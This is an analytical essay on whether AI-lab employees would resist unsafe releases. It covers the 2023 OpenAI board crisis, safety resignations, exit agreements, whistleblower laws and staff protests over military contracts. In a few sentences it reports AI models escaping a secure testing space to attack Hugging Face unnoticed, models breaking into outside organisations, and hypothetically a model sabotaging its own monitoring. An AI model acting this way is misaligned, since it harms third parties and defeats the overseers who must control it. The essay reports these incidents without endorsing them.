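Some of the directors' many complaints about Altman concerned safety. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

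Toner gave more examples in a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that it could not judge whether the company's few formal safety processes worked because Altman gave it inaccurate information about them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes one such case. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

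Staff heard almost none of this at the time. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told them in a memo that the board had not acted over "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices." He blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Some employees may have suspected otherwise, because anonymous sources were telling reporters that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to sell AI products and how to limit harm to the public (Fortune, 2023). But nobody had told the staff that a particular model was dangerous, or that bringing Altman back would make a catastrophe more likely.

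The people involved disagree about how much safety mattered. After Altman's return, a law firm reviewed the events for the new board and, according to Taylor, concluded that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. OpenAI did not release the firm's report to its staff or the public. Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behavior that included dishonesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, because a board that distrusts its chief executive cannot tell whether his assurances about safety are true, even if every current product is harmless.

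The revolt is therefore weak evidence about whether staff would go along with risking everyone's lives, because hardly any of them thought they faced that choice. It is better evidence that staff will not defer to a board that asks for trust without giving reasons. In a real emergency, directors who stopped a release because of a secret test result might lose in the same way if they explained themselves as poorly as OpenAI's did.

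### Why almost everyone signed

The staff had an obvious financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation in April. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reports that three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to fail or go ahead at a lower price after the dismissal. The sale resumed once Altman returned. According to The Information, the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more. A $1 billion purchase would average about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees if nobody else sold. HRKatha reports that staff then got an extra month, until January 5, to decide whether to sell.

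Money can't be the whole explanation, though. If OpenAI had roughly doubled in size each year, as Leo Gao says, about half of the staff had been there for less than a year, and many would have had few or no shares to sell. With 97% signing, most of these newcomers must have signed. And if the staff had carried out their threat, they would have destroyed the value of their own shares. Signing made financial sense only as a bluff they expected to work, or as a way out of a company they thought was already collapsing.

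Many also liked and trusted Altman, who has said that he personally approves every hire. He and Brockman influenced how colleagues understood the dismissal. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that the two men were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But some of the people who helped bring Altman back did not trust him. Toner says that two executives told the board in October that he was not the right person to lead the company to AGI, and sent screenshots to support their complaints. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, who by Sunday was pressing for Altman's reinstatement.

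The board's silence made matters worse. The letter said the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. It also accused them of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." An employee with no opinion of Altman could reasonably object to directors who behaved like this. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

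It is harder to tell how many people signed under pressure. Toner says employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. The exit agreements that came to light in 2024 would have given anyone thinking of leaving another reason to keep quiet. A Fortune (2023) reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter, so it may not have come only from the staff. Once 700 people had signed, everyone could work out who hadn't, and Altman, whom the holdouts had declined to support, was likely to win. The last few dozen signatures are therefore weak evidence of what those employees wanted.

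Fear that the company would collapse is the best-supported explanation. Customers were asking Anthropic and other rivals about switching, and competitors were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). According to Toner, staff heard that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or the company would end. She says this was false, but understands why it persuaded people who had shares to sell, loved their team or cared about their work.

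Sutskever's signature supports this explanation. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had written the case for it, so neither loyalty to Altman nor ignorance of the board's reasons can explain why he signed. He testified that he wanted to save OpenAI from destruction and called his reversal "a Hail Mary," a desperate last attempt. He also said he wasn't worried about losing his equity. His account fits what he did, although he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he said this, and staff had pressured him over the weekend.

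The fear also reinforced itself. An employee who would have preferred to stay under Shear had little reason to if 500 colleagues were leaving, and her signature made the rest more likely to leave. The same mechanism can keep engineers working on a release they all oppose, but at OpenAI it pushed employees to threaten to leave, and nearly all of them had signed within three days of the surprise dismissal.

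The revolt shows that staff can coordinate quickly and that a board may give way to them. But investors, executives and Microsoft were all pressing for the same result, so the staff may not have been decisive. Their threat to leave also carried unusually little risk, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, with the money and computers to continue the same work. Staff who refused to release a dangerous model would be unlikely to get such an offer, because investors have little reason to fund jobs for people who want to slow the work down.

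### The authors of one paper

Some safety-minded researchers may have been less willing to sign. When about 700 employees had signed, a commenter on an online forum checked for ten people who had written an OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One had left the company, and five of the other nine (56%) had signed, compared with about 91% of all staff.

If each of the nine had independently had a 91% chance of signing, the chance of five or fewer signatures would be about 0.6%. But the paper was one of many that somebody could have checked. Among 20 teams of nine, the chance that at least one would have so few signatures is about 11%. Colleagues on a team also influence one another, which makes such clusters more common.

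If the nine are treated as a sample of a larger group, five out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%. The missing four might have objected to the letter, been traveling, or signed later that day with the last few dozen. Other safety researchers publicly sided with the staff, including Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever and called for the board to resign.

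### What $3 million is worth against a risk of death

A proper test of the cynical assumption would require staff to know that a release might kill them and that stopping it would cost them money. The sums can now be very large. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, confirmed in court in May 2026 that his equity was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026).

Suppose an employee holds $10 million in equity and would lose $3 million of it if her company slowed down. How much extra risk of death would she accept to keep the money? US government agencies price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation set at $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would pay about $1,370 each to remove it, or $13.7 million in total to prevent one expected death among them.

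$3 million is about 22% of $13.7 million, so by the official figure she should want the company to go ahead unless the release adds more than 22 percentage points to her own chance of dying.

Hardly anyone would choose that way, because the official figure applies only to small risks. Economists estimate it largely from everyday choices, such as how much extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who accepts $1,370 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death will not accept $13.7 million for certain death, since she could not spend it. The figure is also an average, and rich people will usually pay more for safety because they miss the money less.

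A simple model gives a very different answer. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth improves her life by one point, and that living with only $10,000 would be no better than death. Then $10 million is worth 3 points to her, and $7 million is worth about 2.85. If the release has a chance p of killing her, going ahead is worth 3(1 − p) points, which is more than 2.85 only if p is below about 5%. To accept a 50% risk of death, she would need 6 points if she survived, or $10 billion, while the official figure would price that risk at less than $7 million.

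The model leaves out her family and everyone else, so 5% is probably still too high. Most people in her position would presumably want the company to slow down if they believed the risk was even close to that high.

But she can't make the company slow down. She can only protest, and one protest rarely changes the outcome. Suppose the release adds 5 percentage points to her risk of death, and her resignation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping it. Resigning then lowers her own risk by 1 in 20,000. At the official figure, which suits a risk this small, that reduction is worth $685. Even if she values her own and her family's safety at ten times the official rate, she gains less than $7,000. If half of her equity has not vested, she gives up $5 million.

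A purely selfish employee would therefore stay, but one who cares about strangers would resign. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, her resignation saves 400,000 lives in expectation at a cost to her of $12.50 each, which she could think worthwhile without being unusually altruistic.

This reasoning depends on the employee believing the estimates. If she puts the danger at one in a million and her chance of stopping the release at one in 100,000, resigning saves less than a tenth of a life in expectation, and the cost rises to more than $60 million per life. She may therefore stay silent because she doubts the danger or doubts that anyone would listen to her, so her silence doesn't show that she values her shares above everyone's survival.

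### Staff wealth and giving pledges

Far more employees face this choice than in 2023. By October 2025, OpenAI's staff were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion, almost six times the valuation in the sale that the revolt saved. Anthropic's staff have also had a tender offer. At the price of the company's November listing, about 120,000 shares are worth $10 million.

Some of this money will go to charity. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. If the employee in the example had made the same 80% pledge, a $3 million loss would cost her $600,000 personally. Even by the official figure, she would prefer to slow down once the release added more than about 4 percentage points to her risk of death.

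The pledges still leave a conflict, because her donations would fall by the other $2.4 million. If she planned to spend that money on malaria nets or safety research, she might see a lower share price as a loss to the world, which would give her an unselfish reason to want the company to grow quickly. An employee may act on that reason more readily than on greed and be less likely to question it.

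### Whether Anthropic's staff would revolt too

One forum user has predicted that Anthropic's staff would react much as OpenAI's did if Anthropic's leaders knowingly made the company's shares worth much less, for example by switching from growing as fast as possible to growing only as fast as safety allowed. The user would not be surprised if a significant fraction of the staff left or threatened to leave.

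The forecaster reasoned that if Anthropic's employees cared a great deal about safety, they should be willing to work there for less than OpenAI would pay them. Seeing no significant difference in wages, the forecaster concluded that safety matters relatively little to most of them. The forecaster also considered that Anthropic may have to pay extra because it recruits from a smaller pool of people worried about safety, which could hide the discount they would accept. Another commenter doubted that a smaller pool requires higher pay, since SpaceX recruits people who believe in its mission and they put up with poor working conditions.

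Equal pay is weak evidence, because a company has to pay enough to attract the last person it needs. Suppose Anthropic needs 1,000 engineers. Six hundred would work there for $400,000 because of its mission, but the other 400 want the $500,000 they could earn at OpenAI. If Anthropic pays them all the same, all 1,000 earn $500,000, although most would have accepted less.

Anthropic has already made decisions that cost it sales, such as refusing to sign a new Pentagon deal and withholding Claude Mythos Preview, and no public revolt followed. These cases don't really test the forecast, because the company's value kept rising. Equity hasn't kept everyone there quiet, either. In September 2026, as the listing approached, two current employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon when he resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026).

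Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, employees can see at once what a cautious decision costs them. If its leaders delayed a major model and the share price fell by 30%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $3 million. Unlike OpenAI's board, the leaders could tell her why. If employees still revolted after hearing a full explanation of the danger, that would be much stronger evidence for the cynical assumption that they would choose money over safety than anything that happened in November 2023.

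## Weakened safety promises, resignations and limits on speaking out

In November 2023, hardly anyone at OpenAI could have named a safety promise that Altman's return would break. On several other occasions, staff saw their company weaken a specific safety promise, and some objected. Those cases test the cynical assumption more directly, although no company has yet told its staff that it was accepting a much larger catastrophic risk for profit.

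### The departures that created Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Some senior staff came to believe their colleagues paid too little attention to safety, as Newton recounts in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). These staff were also concerned about how OpenAI was governed, according to ABC15, an Arizona television station. They quit and founded Anthropic in 2021.

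OpenAI made no visible concession to win back the employees who left to found Anthropic. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released its own chatbot within months.

Anthropic's founders took a risk with their careers. By September 2026, Newton writes, Anthropic was a $965 billion company, which nobody could have counted on in 2021. Anyone who leaves a frontier company today to build a safer one knows how well that turned out, so another such departure would be weaker evidence of what people will sacrifice for safety.

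### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. People who spoke to Fortune in spring 2024 said the team never received anything close to that.

The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups. William Saunders, a member of the team, had already left in February. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

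This promise was public and specified a number, and the people it was made to knew that the company wasn't keeping it. Yet their colleagues organized no protest comparable to the letter of November 2023. Altman's dismissal had endangered everyone's job and shares within days, while the shortage of computing power hurt one small team over ten months. OpenAI also broke its word gradually rather than on a single day.

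OpenAI responded to the resignations, or at least to the bad publicity. In late May it created a safety and security committee that included Altman. He left in September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a release. This changed who reviews new models, but OpenAI did not revive the team or its claim to a fifth of the computing power.

Leike soon joined Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune (2024) saw this as a sign that a reputation for safety could help a company recruit when experienced researchers were reportedly getting pay packages as high as $10 million. If so, a company that broke a safety promise would find it harder to hire and keep researchers, even if no remaining employee refused to work.

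### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit parent's control of its business. Twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton, objected in April 2025 in a brief to the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them.

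OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 and left the nonprofit in control. This was the main thing the former employees had asked for, but OpenAI also faced pressure from powerful outsiders. It said it had decided after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring in court. Musk was suing OpenAI, and charities and academics were lobbying the same officials. Only the former employees could testify, as they did in their brief, that they had taken jobs there because of the promise.

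All twelve signers had already left the company. A current employee who signed would have been opposing her employer in court. She would also have been opposing a change that was good for her shares, because it was meant to make raising money easier.

### Anthropic's revised policy and the February 2026 resignations

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic instead said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it didn't make sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors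 were "blazing ahead."

A frontier company dropped a stated safeguard, and its staff did not publicly revolt. Holden Karnofsky, an employee who had worked on the new version, defended it in a long post on LessWrong. This seems to support the cynical assumption, but the staff may have sincerely accepted Kaplan's reason, the race argument.

The revision could still make later resistance harder. Suppose 100 employees have each privately decided to object if the company breaks its policy. Under the old version, all 100 would have known to object at the same moment, when a test gave a dangerous result and the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, they first have to agree on whether Anthropic is ahead and whether the risk is significant, and their managers can dispute both.

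Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on February 9, about two weeks before the new policy appeared. His letter to colleagues warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says he did not give a specific reason for leaving. Newton writes that Sharma had become distressed about the pace of progress and Anthropic's part in it, and that he left to pursue a degree in poetry. His letter made no demand that Anthropic could grant or refuse.

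Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave much more specific reasons. She argued in the New York Times that people had confided in the chatbot because they believed it had no ulterior motives, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had told it. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Her case is a plain conflict between profit and an earlier assurance, but the danger was manipulation of customers rather than a threat to anyone's survival.

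CNN (2026) cited a report from the same week that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team. The company had created the team in 2024, the year it dissolved Superalignment, to promote its goal of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. According to TechSpot (2026), he worked at OpenAI from July 2023 to July 2026, when he moved to Anthropic.

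He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he criticized them for different things. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

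The charge against OpenAI matches Leo Gao's impression that most of its staff do not take extinction seriously, while the charge against Anthropic describes people who believe the race argument. If Coxon is right, staff at both companies might help with a dangerous release. Convincing evidence of danger might be enough to change minds at OpenAI, but Anthropic's staff already believe in the danger and would want to know that rivals were stopping too.

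Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure, but never fake, and said private companies should not be making this decision alone.

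He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares begin to vest after six months. Four months doesn't fit a move in July, but whichever start date is right, he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, and his posts could only lower its value. Critics replied that someone so new could know little about Anthropic. That is a fair criticism, although he had spent three years at OpenAI.

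Coxon's resignation is unusual because he helped make models more capable, while Leike, Saunders and Sharma all worked on safety. The argument from scarcity depends on people with skills like his. One such resignation doesn't stop a training run, but Coxon seems to have hoped other researchers would act too, because he asked them whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions."

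### Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." According to TechSpot, he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

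Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers had ways to nudge AI towards better behavior but no reliable way to align it. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

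Two people with inside knowledge had confirmed much of what Coxon said, and both kept working there. Someone with Hubinger's estimate can reasonably stay if he thinks his work reduces the danger more than his company increases it. As Stanciuc points out, Coxon decided that the race argument did not justify continuing to work, while Hubinger decided that it did and openly described how bad things were.

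Their posts may have taken less courage than it seems. Newton, citing the Washington Post, notes that Hubinger had been saying such things for years, including in a 2022 talk, and he still led alignment science two days after his reply. On September 13 the chief executive told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog. Saying that AI could kill everyone is not dissent at Anthropic, so an employee who publicly opposed the release of a particular model would be a much better test of what the company tolerates.

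Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a terrible blunder or fear marketing. His earlier warnings count against the marketing explanation, since he made them when Anthropic had no such sale to promote.

### Whether the companies moved

By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. The blog attributes the difference to the senior people who confirmed what he said. Events that summer had also made the public more receptive. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), several OpenAI models had worked together to escape a secure testing space and attack Hugging Face, a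 platform where researchers share AI models, without their developers noticing.

On September 12 Amodei published his plan for slowing AI development. He shared many of Coxon's concerns but, as paddo points out, proposed much less. Coxon thought safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

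It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. An essay with a detailed plan probably takes longer than four days to write, and OpenAI's leaders had called for restraint before he resigned. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment work, to its board and safety committee on September 9, the day after the posts, but companies take longer than a day to choose a director. The posts may have made it harder for the companies to back away from things they were already considering, but they did not stop the training of more powerful models. Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training one on August 28, and neither company announced that it would give up its next model.

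Amodei's agreement with Coxon also had limits. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei suggested on CNN that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and Coxon denied this almost immediately. So8res is Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and opposes building superintelligence.

Staff have had clearer success with their companies' politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backs Leading the Future, a political network that opposes much state regulation of AI. By July 2026, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to a group created partly to counter it, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). By October, Brockman had abandoned plans to spend another $25 million. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure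 From Within* (2026), which relays an Axios report, presents this as an example of researchers' growing influence. A political donation is much easier to give up than a new model, because the company can drop it without losing customers.

### What happened to those who spoke

Leike joined a rival, and most of the others left the frontier companies altogether. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which companies lose control of AI. Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

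Joe Benton, who led a safety team at Anthropic, left within days. According to paddo, he had also backed Coxon's account. Benton and Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, joined METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both called for more openness about such incidents. Anthropic had just hired METR to investigate break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations. People who leave for such a job lose their say in the company's decisions but may keep some access to what happens inside it.

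None of these people seems to have suffered lasting career harm. That should not reassure an ordinary employee much, because they had rare skills, and most had savings or a new job waiting. Someone on a work visa with no vested shares would take a larger risk by speaking out and get less attention. If she kept quiet, nobody outside the company would know that she had considered speaking.

### Exit agreements

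Until May 2024, OpenAI could also make leavers pay for speaking. Its staff held equity in the form of profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. Vox revealed that month how the company used them:

1. A departing employee received an agreement that forbade her to criticize OpenAI for the rest of her life. It also forbade her to mention that the agreement existed.
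2. If she did not sign within 60 days, or in some cases a much shorter time, OpenAI could cancel units that had already vested.
3. If she kept her units, the company could still exclude her from tender offers.

The threat covered pay she had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Most people would find that very hard to do, especially to keep a general freedom to criticize before they had anything particular to say.

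Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it, although Vox published company documents with such terms and his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the ban on criticism, unless the ban bound both sides. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

This was the fastest and most complete concession in any of these cases. It cost OpenAI little money, the practice was hard to defend publicly, and current employees had a direct interest in ending it, since they would all leave one day. A demand to delay a model has none of these advantages. Anthropic made a similar concession that July, when a co-founder acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism and said the company would stop using such terms.

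Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and said nothing may have had no complaint, or may have signed one of these agreements. Public criticism by former staff became much more common after the reversal, which suggests that the threat had kept people quiet, though Leike's resignation had also just drawn attention to the subject.

Employees must still protect confidential information, which often includes test results. Google DeepMind has reportedly enforced noncompete clauses that keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025). Some people at OpenAI have complained about restrictions on publishing their research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers one who left over the restrictions. It also reports that OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its work on economics.

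### "Right to Warn" and the law

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away equity.
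- It will create an anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. No frontier company adopted all four principles. Later that year, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns.

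Staff next tried to change the law. California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have protected employees who reported problems. OpenAI opposed it. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it at the end of the month. Since then, 34 Anthropic employees have given a total of $200,000 to support Wiener, and 17 OpenAI employees have given $93,000, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

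Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a frontier developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The reported conduct does not have to be illegal, so the law partly fills the gap that the 13 had described. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

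The law protects much less than its definition of catastrophe suggests. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training and notices something alarming may not be covered, and a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't be either. The law does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. The danger must also be specific. An employee who has seen a model sabotage its own monitoring could probably meet that standard, but one who thinks the next model carries a 2% chance of disaster, but can't explain why, might not.

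Other laws give whistleblowers some further protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act, from August 2026. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would give AI whistleblowers federal protection.

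These laws all make it safer for employees to speak out, but none gives an employee the power to stop a release. For her report to have an effect, the official who receives it has to understand it and have the authority to act on it. The laws could most strengthen the argument from numbers, because a single well-placed employee can now warn the state without first deciding to give up her job.

### Who is left

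Each resignation informs the public but also removes an objector from the company. If worried employees are the most likely to leave, the company could become less cautious each time one does.

Hiring can dilute the influence of worried employees even faster than resignations do. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are seriously worried about catastrophic risk. In one year, 40 of the worried employees and 20 of the others leave, and the company hires 1,000 people, of whom 100 are worried. The worried share falls from 20% to about 13%. If the 40 had stayed, it would still have fallen to about 15%. Most of the decline comes from hiring, so the worried share could fall at a fast-growing company even if nobody resigned in protest. The resignations would do more damage if all 40 came from the team that decides whether a model is safe to release.

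No published data show how resignations have affected the views of the employees who remain. That would take a survey of the same workforce before and after a wave of departures. The closest available evidence is a headcount. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the group working on the long-term safety of AGI at OpenAI had shrunk from about 30 to about 16, with people "individually giving up." His figures show that objectors left, but not whether the people who stayed were less worried than those who left.

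Figures on job changes suggest that people also sort themselves between companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. Fortune reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers. Pay, prestige and the prospect of a rising share price could also explain much of the movement. To the extent that safety does explain it, employees who were worried about safety moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and stayed in the industry.

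Anthropic's leaders seem to fear that the company's success will attract employees who are less committed to its mission. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Amodei was concerned about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. Another Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), reports that the company has asked job candidates directly about money and the mission. A candidate who wants the money can easily guess the right answer, and coaching companies now prepare people for such interviews.

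Marks's remark about seniority points the other way. If the most worried people kept leaving, those who had stayed longest should be the least worried, but he says that senior staff are more concerned. He was giving an impression, and senior people may be worried because they see more of what is coming. But his remark is also consistent with people leaving because they think it wrong to stay, rather than because they are more worried than their colleagues. A survey of fears would miss this. Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, but only Coxon concluded that he had to leave. Suppose that 100 researchers all put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and that the 15 who think it wrong to continue resign. The average estimate among the other 85 is still 10%, but the company has lost everyone who was ready to refuse.

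## Staff protests over military work, 2018 to 2026

Unlike most of the people who resigned over safety, staff who protest against military contracts usually make a demand that their company could simply grant. They want it to refuse or end a particular deal, which would cost it money. Google employees have made such demands since 2018. Theirs is the longest record of an AI company's staff opposing their employer over a principle with money at stake.

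These protests are evidence of how much power staff have, but not of what they think about catastrophic risk. An engineer can object to helping the military choose drone targets while thinking that the idea of human extinction from AI is absurd. She also has less of a selfish reason to resist a military contract than to resist her company abandoning safety, because the contract doesn't threaten her own life. But a fight over a contract should be easier to win than one over a flagship model, because a single contract matters much less to the company.

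### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video. Working through a contractor in Virginia helped Google conceal its role, according to The Intercept (2018).

When the news came out the following spring, more than 3,100 employees signed a letter of protest. The count later passed 4,000, or about 5% of the 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces their two demands, that Google cancel Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. The signers also rejected an early form of the race argument, writing that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the work any less risky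 for Google (Common Dreams, 2018). About a dozen people resigned.

On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). In AI principles published six days later, Google promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would still work with the military. Staff got most of what they wanted, but Google finished the contract instead of canceling it and did not rule out all military technology.

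The evidence that staff caused Google to leave Project Maven is unusually good. Greene reportedly gave the backlash as the reason (The Next Web, *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends*, 2018), and Android Authority (2018) adds that she said it had been bad for the company. Both accounts go back to one report of one meeting, and the backlash included outsiders, such as the academics who joined Asaro in supporting the employees. But Google had no obvious commercial reason to quit. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion, so Google could easily afford to lose it.

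The protest did not end the drone program, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. It succeeded for employees who wanted no part in drone strikes, but it may not have reduced the number of strikes. A protest over catastrophic risk would succeed only if it lowered the overall risk, since a disaster would kill the protesters whichever company caused it.

### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

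Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. It gives Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers advanced AI tools, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

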